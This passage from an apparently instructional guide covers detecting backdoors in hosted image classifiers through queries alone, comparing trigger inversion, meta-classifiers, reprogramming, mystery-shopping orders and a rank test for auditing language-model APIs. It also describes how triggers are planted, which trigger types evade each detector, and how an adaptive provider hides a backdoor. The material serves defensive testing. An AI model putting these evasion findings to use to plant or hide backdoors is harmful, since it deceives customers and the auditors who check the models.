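In a simplified example with only two masks, a pixel has g = 0.5. The mask that covers the pixel gives a loss of 1.2, and the one that leaves it uncovered gives 2.0. The two terms are 1.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.2 and 2.0 × 2 × (−0.5) = −2.0, with an average of −0.4. A negative gradient means the loss falls as the probability rises, so B3D raises the probability. With only two masks, the result could easily be due to other pixels that differ between them, so the method draws 50. Dong and colleagues obtained similar results with any number from 20 to 100.

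Every mask B3D samples consists of zeros and ones, so it is less likely than Neural Cleanse to converge on a faint mask that covers half the image.

#### Searching without clean images

B3D can use a similar gradient estimate to turn random noise into synthetic images. The tester needs the same number of these images for each class. If the classifier already assigned most of them to "speed limit", a tiny mask would be enough to move the rest into that class, which would then look infected whether or not the model had a backdoor.

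Random noise worked for the small images of CIFAR-10 and the German road signs of GTSRB, with 100 synthetic images per class. It did not work for ImageNet, whose images have many more pixels, so Dong and colleagues instead used pictures from BigGAN, an existing image generator. A tester without clean images may therefore need a suitable generator, which could be hard to find for a specialised task such as reading medical scans.

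#### What the accuracies include

Dong and colleagues tested 200 models on CIFAR-10, 172 on GTSRB and 200 on a ten-class part of ImageNet. A quarter of the models in each group were clean, and the rest were backdoored with small patch triggers. The last column below applies a stricter rule to the same results, counting a backdoored model as correct only if B3D flagged the target class and no other.

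| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | B3D, clean images | B3D, synthetic images | B3D with clean images, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GTSRB | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 66.3% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

On GTSRB, B3D recognised all 129 backdoored models, but in 58 of them it also flagged classes without a planted trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged such classes in 49. Both methods were right that these models were backdoored, but a city trying to identify the targeted sign would often have been left with several candidates. Dong and colleagues checked one such CIFAR-10 model and found that the extra class had a working trigger. They suggest that poisoning can affect classes the attacker never targeted.

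B3D's lead over Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 comes from raising fewer false alarms. It flagged 2 of 50 clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged 8, and both caught at least 98% of the backdoored ones. On a second type of network, VGG-16, each flagged 1 of 50 clean models, and Neural Cleanse was more accurate, at 98.5% against 97.0%. These results support the claim that B3D does about as well on small patches as a method that uses gradients, but not that it does better.

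The triggers that B3D recovers work, but they often differ from the planted ones in position and appearance. In five models with a one-pixel trigger, Dong and colleagues moved the pixel around the image and found that it worked in many other positions. A tester should therefore judge a recovered trigger by its attack success rate (ASR) on fresh images, not by whether it looks like something an attacker would choose.

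#### The query cost

Each iteration of B3D scores 50 masks and 50 colour variations, and every scoring uses a whole batch of images. For a batch of B images, T iterations and C classes, the total is:

queries = 100 × B × T × C

Dong and colleagues used 100 queries per image in each iteration and ran the search until it converged. They do not report the batch size (B) or the number of iterations (T), so the total number of queries cannot be calculated. Assuming a batch of 32 images and 1,000 iterations, searching all classes would take 32 million queries for a ten-class model and about 138 million for a 43-class model. With the same batch size, a tester with 200,000 queries could complete 62 iterations for a single class.

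### AEVA: working from hard labels

B3D cannot work from hard labels, because most small changes to a mask do not affect the label. *AEVA* avoids this problem by working at the decision boundary, where a very small change can flip the label.

It first simplifies the problem. If μ = m·p is the visible part of the trigger, the stamping formula becomes:

x' = x + μ − m·x

The last term removes the part of the image that the trigger covers. When the mask is small, omitting it changes the loss by at most a constant times the number of covered pixels. The tester can therefore search for an ordinary adversarial change μ, added to one image at a time, and look at its shape.

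The shape of the change matters because a backdoored model reacts strongly to the trigger's area. *AEVA* proves that, for two simple kinds of model, the change concentrates in that area as the number of poisoned examples grows. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. On a CIFAR-10 model with a 4-by-4 trigger, the change towards the infected class had a sharp peak, while the change towards a clean class was spread across the image.

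To find the change, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It mixes the test image with an image of the target class, adjusting the proportions until the mixture lies on the boundary between the two labels.
2. It adds 200 small random changes to the mixture, one at a time, and records +1 if the label is the target class and −1 if it is not.
3. It multiplies each random change by its result, after subtracting the average result, and takes the mean. This approximates the gradient.
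4. It uses the estimate to improve the adversarial change, and repeats the process.
5. It divides the finished change by its total size and records the largest entry, called the peak.

#### Why one image is not enough

The peaks of infected and clean classes overlap. In a comparison of 1,000 changes of each kind, about 47% of the infected peaks fell within the range of the clean ones. *AEVA* attributes this overlap to images that are easy to misclassify even without the trigger, for which the search finds a change outside the trigger's area.

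A tester who looked at a single image would therefore miss an infected class almost half the time. The remedy is to examine several images and keep only the highest peak. If n images behave independently, the chance that all of their peaks fall within the clean range is 0.47 to the power n:

| Images examined | Chance of missing the infected class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 4.9% |
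| 6 | 1.1% |

The independence assumption is doubtful. All the images pass through the same model, and the 47% comes from an experiment with one infected label. If a model's backdoor never produces sharp peaks, examining more images will not help. If 5% of backdoored models were like this (an invented figure), the overall chance of missing a backdoor couldn't fall below 5%, however many images the tester used.

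Taking the maximum also gives clean classes more chances to produce a high peak by accident. The method therefore compares classes with each other instead of using a fixed cut-off. For each possible target class, it takes the highest peak among 40 images from every other class, adds these maxima together, and runs the outlier test on the totals. It flags any class with an index above 4, a threshold chosen on separate clean and backdoored models.

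#### Results and cost

The tests used 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets. A backdoored model counted as correctly identified only if the method flagged the infected class and no others. The AUROC columns are for BadNets patches.

| Dataset | Backdoored models correct | Clean models correct | AUROC, AEVA | AUROC, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 95.4% | 0.930 | 0.976 |
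| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 97.5% | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.988 | 0.956 |

These are strong results for a method that sees only labels, and they use a stricter rule than the accuracies reported for B3D.

The main obstacle is the number of queries. A ten-class model has 90 pairs of a source class and a target class. With 40 images for each source class and 200 queries per gradient estimate, one improvement step for every image takes 90 × 40 × 200 = 720,000 queries, not counting those that locate the boundary. For 43 classes, it takes about 14.4 million. The search needs more than one step, but the paper does not give the number. Using fewer source classes reduces the number of queries. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, images from eight of them were enough to find the backdoor in most models.

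### DeBackdoor: searching one kind of trigger at a time

B3D and AEVA look for any small change. DeBackdoor, a detector by Popovic and colleagues, instead takes a list of trigger types and searches each type separately. For a patch, the search varies the location, size, shape and colours. For a blended trigger, it varies a faint pattern over the whole image. For WaNet, an attack that bends the image slightly, it varies the grid of numbers that controls the bending.

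The search does not use the plain ASR, which changes only when a label does. Popovic and colleagues define δ as the target class's confidence minus the highest confidence among the other classes, and average this quantity over the test images:

1 / (1 + e^(−λ·δ))

Suppose a patch on a stop sign gives "speed limit" a confidence of 0.1 and "stop sign" 0.8, so δ is −0.7. A slightly different patch gives 0.2 and 0.7, so δ is −0.5. The predicted label is "stop sign" both times, but with λ = 5 the quantity rises from 0.03 to 0.08, and the search can use this increase to favor the second patch.

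The published settings do not quite fit this definition. If δ comes from probabilities, it cannot exceed 1, and with the recommended λ of 0.6 the average cannot exceed 65%. Yet Popovic and colleagues report values up to 99.9% and use a threshold of 95%. They may have calculated δ from logits, the unbounded numbers that a network converts into probabilities. A tester who receives all the confidence scores can recover the difference between two logits by subtracting the logarithm of one probability from that of the other, unless the service rounds the probabilities too coarsely.

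The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger, makes a small random change at each step, and keeps the change if the score rises. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, many early on and fewer as the search goes on, which helps it leave a mediocre solution. Popovic and colleagues used 32 clean images and 10,000 steps, or 320,000 queries per class for each type of trigger. Checking a ten-class model for patches would take 3.2 million queries, or almost four days at ten queries a second. They found 1,000 steps sufficient for WaNet and for LIRA, an attack that computes faint noise for each image.

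DeBackdoor reports a backdoor if the best trigger it finds scores above the threshold. Because it does not compare classes, it can still detect a backdoor when several classes are infected. The table shows the average scores for clean models and for models in which the trigger sends every class to one target.

| Dataset | WaNet, clean | WaNet, backdoored | LIRA, clean | LIRA, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
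| CIFAR-10 | 28.8% | 99.9% | 15.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | 46.9% | 99.8% | 10.2% | 93.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.1% | 99.9% | 16.0% | 98.6% |

The AUROC was 1.00 in all six comparisons, but a tester also needs a suitable threshold. The LIRA models on CIFAR-10 have an average score of 75% in the table, so at least some must score below 95%, and a tester who used 95% as the threshold would pass them. A threshold of 50% would suit the averages in the table better, though a tester should use separate reference models to choose the threshold.

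The detector did less well on some triggers that work only on images from one class. For photo filters on GTSRB, it detected 74% of the backdoored models at a false positive rate (FPR) of 4%. For patches on CIFAR-10, it detected 88% at the same FPR. Neural Cleanse reportedly detected 7% on the same task at an FPR of 5%.

Popovic and colleagues also tested a semantic backdoor that made models misclassify rams only when they stood in a green meadow. DeBackdoor caught every backdoored model without a false alarm, while the best of six other detectors caught 62%. The result is encouraging, but it covers one network and one dataset.

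They compare the detector to antivirus software, because it may miss a new kind of trigger until someone adds a template for it. The REStore method also searches for triggers through queries, but it uses rare-event simulation. It starts with many random candidates, then repeatedly selects the most successful ones and generates new candidates from them.

### Model X-ray: mapping the labels around clean images

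A tester can look for signs of a backdoor without reconstructing a trigger. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that needs only hard labels and 60 clean images. It takes three images at a time, such as a frog, a ship and a dog, and treats each as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The detector places a grid of 100 by 100 points on the plane through these three points, converts each grid point back into an image, and queries the classifier for that image's label. It then colours the grid points by label to produce a map.

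The labels of the three images cover large areas of a clean model's map but smaller areas of a backdoored model's map, where the target label surrounds them. In Su and colleagues' examples, the target label covers as much as 80% to 90% of the map. They suggest that the backdoor creates a shortcut, so that even a modest change to an ordinary image leads to the target label.

The method summarises each map in two ways. The first is the share of the area with the labels of the three clean images. The second is the Rényi entropy, which is low when one label dominates:

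entropy = 1/(1 − α) · log(Σ p^α), with α = 10

Here p is the share of the map that each label covers. Suppose the labels on a clean model's map cover 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 1.26. If one label covers 85% and three others cover 5% each, the entropy is about 0.18. The method averages each measure over 20 maps, and a low average is suspicious.

Twenty maps of 10,000 points take 200,000 queries, regardless of the number of classes. Su and colleagues tested seven attacks on four combinations of dataset and network. For each combination, they used 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models per attack. The table gives the AUROC for the area measure and for Neural Cleanse.

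| Dataset and network | Area measure, average | Area measure, worst attack | Neural Cleanse, average | Neural Cleanse, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 0.892 | 0.747 | 0.768 | 0.535 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet-V3 | 0.978 | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.661 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-34 | 0.980 | 0.900 | 0.874 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet (ten classes), ViT | 0.944 | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.683 |

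Neural Cleanse's results depend heavily on the models used to test it. Its AUROC for BadNets on CIFAR-10 is 0.881 here, but *AEVA* reports 0.976, so a tester cannot rank detectors by comparing figures from different papers.

Su and colleagues also set thresholds on a small group of models and applied the method to downloaded ones, with accuracies of 87.5% on CIFAR-10, 93.75% on GTSRB and 100% on CIFAR-100. All three are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a small test. The thresholds for the area measure were 0.184, 0.134 and 0.040 respectively, so using the CIFAR-10 threshold on CIFAR-100 could flag many clean models. The method therefore needs reference models for each task, even though it does not learn from them.

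A hosted service may also be unable to accept some of the pixel values in the maps, which extend beyond the three images by a factor of five in each direction. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in one image and 0.6 in another, a point five times as far from the first image along the same line has a brightness of 2.2, when white is 1. A service that accepts ordinary image files cannot receive such a value, so the tester would have to cut it off at 1. That changes the map, so the tester should check on reference models that the method still works with the values cut off.

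### Triggers that the searches miss

#### Large patches

AEVA becomes unreliable when the patch measures about 14 by 14 pixels on a 64-by-64 image, or roughly 5% of the picture, because the peak flattens out. DeBackdoor's AUROC on handwritten digits fell from 1.0 to 0.9 because some triggers measured 10 by 10 pixels on a 28-by-28 image. A patch that large can redraw the digit, so its search also succeeds on clean models. Popovic and colleagues found that such patches mostly turned the digits into 8s.

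*AEVA* argues that large triggers are impractical because people would notice them. That is reasonable when someone looks at the images, but a traffic camera may send a picture of a sign to a hosted service without anyone seeing it.

#### Blended triggers

A pattern blended into the whole image covers every pixel, so its mask is large. Dong and colleagues report 100% detection of a blended attack, but they blended only a 3-by-3 patch. Su and colleagues report that whole-image blending evades Model X-ray's entropy measure, and they think such triggers may not create the usual shortcut. DeBackdoor, which has a template for blended patterns, reached an AUROC of 1.0 on four datasets.

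Adding very slight random noise to ordinary images may reveal the faintest blended triggers with far fewer queries. *AEVA* reports an experiment with CIFAR-10 models whose trigger was a pattern at 10% strength. The noise changed the label of 67.8% of images when the pattern covered the whole image, compared with 1.4% when it was a 4-by-4 patch and 0.2% for a clean model. A tester could repeat this with a few thousand hard-label queries, but would need clean models for comparison because a model may also be sensitive to noise without having a backdoor.

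#### Input-specific triggers

WaNet changes different pixels in every image, so no single patch matches its trigger. In Popovic and colleagues' tests, AEVA's results on WaNet were close to chance, and B3D beat chance only on handwritten digits. DeBackdoor succeeds on WaNet because it searches for the warping rule, which is the same for every image. WaNet reverses the signal that Model X-ray uses. The clean labels cover a larger area than in a clean model, so a tester who flags small areas would pass the backdoored model.

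LIRA also changes each image differently, but models with this backdoor tend to learn a fixed pattern as a by-product. Popovic and colleagues found that searching for a single pattern could therefore detect these models.

#### Several targets or several triggers

Su and colleagues varied the number of source and target classes in BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10, up to an all-to-all attack, with ten models for each arrangement:

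| Source classes and targets | Neural Cleanse | Entropy measure | Area measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes to one target | 0.881 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One class to one target | 0.826 | 0.829 | 0.862 |
| Five classes to five targets | 0.284 | 0.638 | 0.862 |
| Ten classes to ten targets | 0.439 | 0.423 | 0.746 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The area measure works best because it depends on how much the region with clean labels shrinks, regardless of which labels replace them.

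DeBackdoor can find all-to-all backdoors by searching with images from one source class at a time. A complete check of a ten-class model then takes 90 searches instead of ten.

Detection is also less accurate when several triggers share the same target. *AEVA* reports a detection accuracy of 81.7% with two patches on Tiny ImageNet and 48.3% with three. Adding up the five largest entries of each adversarial change, instead of only the largest, raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3%. An attacker who knew about this correction could presumably plant more triggers, although four or more lowered the models' own accuracy by at least 3.7 points.

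Researchers have also designed some attacks, including BELT and GRASP, specifically to resist trigger inversion.

### Choosing a method

The query figures below are calculated from the settings in each paper.

| Method | Access | Clean data | Queries | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients | A set of clean images | Not usable through queries | Faint masks on clean models; many infected classes |
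| B3D (Dong and colleagues) | Confidence scores | Clean or synthetic images | 100 per image in the batch, per iteration and class | WaNet; all-to-all attacks |
| *AEVA* | Hard labels | 40 images per class | 720,000 per step for ten classes | Large patches; WaNet; three or more infected classes |
| DeBackdoor (Popovic and colleagues) | Confidence scores | 32 images | 320,000 per class and trigger type | Trigger types without a template; patches large enough to redraw the object |
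| Model X-ray (Su and colleagues) | Hard labels | 60 images | 200,000 in total | Whole-image blending (entropy measure); WaNet (area measure); many targets |

A precise threat model can reduce the number of queries a search needs. The city in the earlier template has 200,000 queries, receives confidence scores, and is concerned about a sticker that turns any sign into "speed limit", so it only needs to search for patches aimed at that class. DeBackdoor could do this with 32 images and 6,000 steps, which would take 192,000 queries and leave 8,000 for trying the best patch on fresh photographs. The published tests used 10,000 steps, so the inspector should first run the shorter search on some of the city's 20 reference models, including a few with planted stickers, to see how often it finds the sticker and how often it finds an equally good patch in a clean model. These runs would not use any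 of the 200,000 queries.

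## Comparing a hosted model with reference models

Trigger inversion finds a backdoor only if the search covers the kind of trigger the attacker used. A tester who cannot guess that kind can instead compare the suspect model with reference models, whose origin the tester knows, and check whether it answers like the clean ones. This usually requires fewer queries to the service but more model training.

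### MNTD: a classifier trained on other models' answers

In Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the tester trains a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their answers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, describe three stages:

1. The tester trains many clean and many backdoored reference models for the suspect's task, giving each backdoored model a different random trigger.
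2. The tester sends the same ten inputs to every reference model and joins the confidence scores into one list per model. For a ten-class task, each list has 100 numbers. The meta-classifier learns from these lists.
3. The tester sends the ten inputs to the suspect and runs the meta-classifier on its list.

The random triggers follow an extended version of the stamping formula:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

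Here t is the trigger's pattern and α is its transparency. If α is 0, the pattern replaces the pixels under the mask, as a sticker would. If α is 0.9, a pixel with brightness 0.5 under a pattern value of 1.0 becomes 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The tester also draws the mask, the target label and the poisoning rate at random.

The ten inputs start as random noise. Training adjusts them together with the meta-classifier to make the outputs of clean and backdoored models differ as much as possible. This requires gradients only from the reference models, which the tester owns. The tester queries the suspect model ten times, compared with 200,000 times for Model X-ray.

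Xu and colleagues tested the method on images, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. They assumed that the tester has little data, so they trained the reference models on 2% of the training set. These models were much less accurate than the suspects (39% against 61% on CIFAR-10), but the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 0.920 for patches and 0.955 for blended triggers. It was above 0.99 for handwritten digits and spoken commands, and lowest for film reviews, at 0.892. The film-review test sent its queries to the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers. An interface that accepts only text does not expose that layer.

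The main results used 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored reference models, although 128 of each also gave good results on the two image tasks with patches. Detection depended heavily on the backdoored models. When Xu and colleagues trained the meta-classifier on clean models alone, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 patches fell to 0.640, and for blended triggers on digits it was no better than chance. An evaluator using MNTD therefore doesn't have to guess the exact trigger, but needs a broad range of backdoored examples. Xu and colleagues report that MNTD also detects attacks outside that range.

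An attacker who knows the whole system could try to evade the test. To counter this, the tester chooses part of the system at random just before the test and retrains the rest to match, so that the attacker cannot prepare for it. The AUROC against such attackers was about 0.9.

### BProm: giving the suspect an unrelated task

BProm, the detector from *Prompting the Unseen*, uses far fewer reference models. It relies on how a backdoor distorts a classifier's internal representation of images. Because a trigger can push any image into the target class, that class comes to border all the others. According to the paper, this distortion makes the classifier harder to adapt to a new task.

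#### The three stages

The tester first trains ten clean and ten backdoored reference models on a small set of clean images from the suspect's task. One kind of backdoor is enough, and the main tests used a BadNets patch.

The second stage adapts every model to an unrelated task without changing its weights. The tester takes a public dataset such as STL-10, which has ten classes of animal and vehicle photographs, shrinks each photograph and surrounds it with the same border of adjustable pixels. The tester then adjusts the border until the model classifies as many photographs as possible correctly. A road-sign classifier has no label for "aeroplane", so one of its sign labels has to stand for it. This test uses adversarial reprogramming, which Cerreta and Costa discuss as an attack.

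The tester calculates the border for the reference models with gradients, and finds the border for the suspect model with a search method such as CMA-ES, which tries many borders, keeps the best and generates new ones around them.

In the last stage, the tester sends some of the bordered photographs to each adapted model and joins that model's confidence scores into a list, as in MNTD. The tester then trains a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to distinguish the lists of clean reference models from those of backdoored ones, and uses it to classify the suspect model's list.

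The accuracy of the adapted models partly supports the idea behind the method. CIFAR-10 models with one target class classified 32.9% of the STL-10 photographs correctly, and those with three target classes classified 23.4% correctly. For a blended trigger, accuracy fell from 53.0% at a 5% poisoning rate to 39.9% at 20%. However, the random forest takes all the scores as input, so its output may also depend on other differences between the models.

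#### The numbers and what they rest on

On CIFAR-10, BProm had an AUROC of 1.0 for all eight attacks in the main comparison, even though the reference models contained only one kind of backdoor. The number of reference models made a clear difference for blended triggers:

| Reference models | AUROC, blended trigger on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.874 |
| 20 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 1.000 |

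Preparing the detector with 20 reference models took 4.8 hours for ResNet-18 networks on a workstation with one graphics card.

The BProm paper compares its 20 reference models with 256 for MNTD, and reports an AUROC of 1.0 for both BadNets and blended triggers, against 0.92 and 0.955 for MNTD. The two MNTD values match the results that Xu and colleagues published for CIFAR-10, which came from 4,096 reference models. Xu and colleagues also tested suspect models with an accuracy of about 60%, while BProm's had an accuracy above 92%, and the backdoor settings differed between the two papers. The results show that BProm can work with 20 reference models, but not that it would beat MNTD on the same suspect models with the same clean data.

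Some of BProm's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the main comparison, the AUROC for the blended trigger was 1.0, at a poisoning rate the paper lists as 0.3%. In the test of poisoning rates described earlier, the AUROC was only 0.607 at 5%, although a higher rate should make detection easier if poisoning distorts the classifier. The averages for larger datasets also differ between the paper's text and its table. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the text gives 0.899 and the table 0.979, and for ImageNet the text gives 0.9996 and the table 0.957. An independent replication would help settle which figures are right.

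The result can also depend on the choice of unrelated task. With house numbers instead of STL-10, the AUROC for road-sign models fell to 0.867 for BadNets and to 0.5 (chance level) for WaNet. A tester should therefore try the unrelated dataset on spare reference models first.

#### What the tester has to supply

BProm needs clean images from the suspect model's task. The tests used 10%, 5% or 1% of the standard test set, which for CIFAR-10 means 1,000, 500 or 100 images. Even with 1%, the AUROC stayed at 1.0, which means the detector ranked the models correctly. But for blended triggers on road signs, its cut-off was in the wrong place, and the F1 score with 1% of the data was only 0.782. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

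BProm also needs a confidence score for every class, so the published method does not work with hard labels. The paper does not say how many queries the method uses, but most would go into finding the suspect model's border. The city in the running example has 200,000 queries, which would let its inspector score 1,000 candidate borders on 200 photographs each. That might be too few, because a border around a 16-by-16 picture in a 32-by-32 colour image has 2,304 adjustable values.

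A weak search could also cause a false alarm. A suspect model with a poor border does badly on the unrelated task, and BProm treats poor adaptation as a sign of a backdoor. The inspector can check for this by using CMA-ES with the same number of queries to find borders for some clean reference models, then seeing whether the detector flags them.

### Mystery shopping: ordering a model to test the provider

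MNTD and BProm have to work without the provider's training data. In the mystery-shopping design by Berta and colleagues, the consumer protection authority itself supplies the data and the training recipe for the model it orders, so it can train matching reference models on its own computers.

The design is meant to detect semantic backdoors. To plant one, Berta and colleagues added images from an unrelated category to one class, such as fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". The backdoored models gave the target label to about 90% of such images without losing accuracy on ordinary images. The authority's pool normally held 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones.

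#### Measuring the distance

To compare two models, the authority sends both the same inputs, calculates a distance for each input and combines the distances into one number. The most reliable distance was based on the angle between the two lists of logits:

distance = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| × |z₂|)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two models' logits for one input. Suppose one three-class model gives logits of (4, 1, 0) and another gives (3, 2, 0). The dot product z₁ · z₂ is 4×3 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 14, and the vectors' lengths are √17 and √13, so the cosine distance is 1 − 14/14.87, or about 0.06. If the second model gives (0, 1, 4) instead, the distance is about 0.94.

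The best way to combine the distances was to take their standard deviation. For example, distances of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 have a standard deviation of about 0.01. If the last distance is 0.90 instead, the standard deviation rises to about 0.36. A backdoor that changes a model's answers to only some inputs would raise the standard deviation in a similar way.

A customer of a hosted model may not be able to calculate this distance, because interfaces return probabilities rather than logits. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the angle but not the probabilities, so the distance can't be calculated from the probabilities alone. Berta and colleagues also tried distances based on probabilities, and one based only on whether the two labels differ. A tester can use those through an interface after setting a new threshold.

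The comparison also depends on which inputs the authority uses. It can send training images, test images or random noise as ordinary queries. It can also use adversarial examples computed for the suspect model, or "inverted" images. To make an inverted image, the authority searches for an input that the suspect model confidently places in a class but represents internally very differently from that class's ordinary images. For the model with fruit in its "horse" class, these images looked like fruit. The published versions of the adversarial and inverted-image methods need access to the model's internals, so the authority can use them only if the service lets the customer download the model it ordered.

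#### Results

The table gives Youden's J for four kinds of input. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training means training a model on images altered to fool it, which makes it less sensitive to small changes to the input.

| Inputs | Needs internals | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
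|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | No | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | No | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Adversarial examples | Yes | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Inverted images | Yes | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Ordinary test images worked as well as any other inputs, which helps a tester who can only query the model. The authority can also improve its chances of detecting a backdoor by ordering adversarial training. K-Arm, a detector that looks for small triggers, had a J of only −0.07 to 0.36 on the same two datasets, probably because semantic backdoors have no small pattern to find.

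A J of 1.00 means that all 28 models were classified correctly, and 0.86 means 26 of 28. With so few models, the lower confidence limit for a measured J of 1.00 is 0.80. The results are also somewhat optimistic because Berta and colleagues chose the distance and the standard deviation after comparing many combinations on mostly the same models. With those choices fixed, test images gave a J of 1.00 on a vision transformer and 0.86 on a newer convolutional network, but only 0.43 on a dataset of dog breeds and 0.50 on one of 100 people's faces. A company that needs a face-recognition model cannot choose an easier task for its order, as an authority can.

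#### A provider who adapts

Berta and colleagues then gave the provider full knowledge of the test. This provider first trains a clean model, copies its weights, and continues training the copy on poisoned data to minimise:

α × classification loss + (1 − α) × distance from the clean model

The second term applies only to clean images. A small α puts more weight on hiding the backdoor but also makes it harder to activate. Test images worked less well against these models, and inverted images became the best choice, especially at low α.

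In a final test, the suspects were 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, 15 of them from adaptive providers. With 180 reference models, inverted images gave a J of 0.72, or 43 correct verdicts out of 50, and test images gave 0.48, or 37 out of 50. With pools of 28 reference models, the average J was 0.68 for inverted images and 0.39 for test images. An authority that expects an adaptive provider should therefore insist on receiving the model itself. These results exclude the best-hidden backdoors, because every adaptive suspect had an α of at least 0.5 and an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 25%.

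#### What one order can reveal

The authority learns only about the model it ordered, so a provider who backdoors only models for banks would pass. If a provider backdoors a random 10% of orders, the authority needs 29 orders for a 95% chance of receiving at least one backdoored model, because 0.9 to the power 29 is about 0.05. Repeated orders also make false alarms more likely. With a false positive rate of 5% per order, an honest provider would have about a 77% chance of at least one false alarm in 29 independent orders.

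An alarm can also have a cause other than a backdoor, whether innocent or dishonest. For example, a provider who saves money by training for less time than agreed produces a model that is further from the clean models. Berta and colleagues point out that customers would want to know about this too.

The estimated cost is about 100 times that of training one model, mostly for the pool of reference models. The authority can reuse the pool as long as the task stays secret. The design does not work for a service built on the provider's private data, because the authority can't train a matching pool. That excludes the city's road-sign classifier unless the vendor agrees to train a version on the city's data.

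### A rank test for language models

Training 20 reference copies of a large language model for one inspection is impractical. But many hosted services run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so a tester can run the published weights locally as the reference and check whether the service is running the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this by comparing a set of answers from the service with a set from the reference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a version that sends each prompt to the service only once.

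#### How the ranks work

For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the service and many from the local reference model, with the same settings. The tester then scores every answer by finding each token's position in the reference model's ranking of likely next tokens, taking the natural logarithm of each position, and averaging the logarithms over the answer. If an answer has three tokens in positions 1, 1 and 4, its score is (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3, or about 0.46. A higher score means that the answer's tokens are generally less likely under the reference model.

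The next step is to see where the service's answer falls among the reference answers:

r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / number of reference answers

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose the service's answer scores 0.46. Of 20 reference answers, 11 score lower, 2 score the same and 7 score higher. If U is 0.5, then r = (11 + 0.5 × 2)/20 = 0.60.

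If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference answers, so over many prompts the values of r spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest value. For four prompts, the evenly spaced positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The two services below are invented:

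| Service | Ranks in order | ω² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.61 |

The cut-off for a 5% false alarm rate is about 0.46 for large samples and slightly lower for small ones, so the test flags service B. The reference model consistently assigns lower probability to service B's answers than to its own. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts, with 100 reference answers per prompt.

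#### Detection power

The power of a test is the share of trials in which it detects a real difference. A dishonest provider can reduce this power by answering only some queries with the substitute model. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the proportion of queries answered by the substitute from 0 to 100% and calculated the average power over the whole range. Two identical models would score about 0.05, because the test raises a false alarm in 5% of trials.

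The table compares the rank test with a test that counts differing characters, taken from the earlier work on model equality. Quantized models store their weights with fewer bits, which makes them cheaper to run. A jailbreak prompt is an instruction meant to bypass a model's safety training.

| Hidden change | Rank test | Character test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
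| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit weights | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Jailbreak prompts added to Gemma or Mistral | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

The rank test is good at finding changes that affect most answers, but it could not tell two of the three 8-bit models from the originals. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 500 examples, and the test detected the change within the first pass through the data.

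On live services, the test found a difference in 96% of trials for Llama at the provider Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the same model on another type of graphics card. These results show that the services' answers differed from the reference, but not why. A formatting detail can be enough to distort a test's result. The character test flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the interface dropped a space at the start of each answer, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials.

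### Providers who recognise a test

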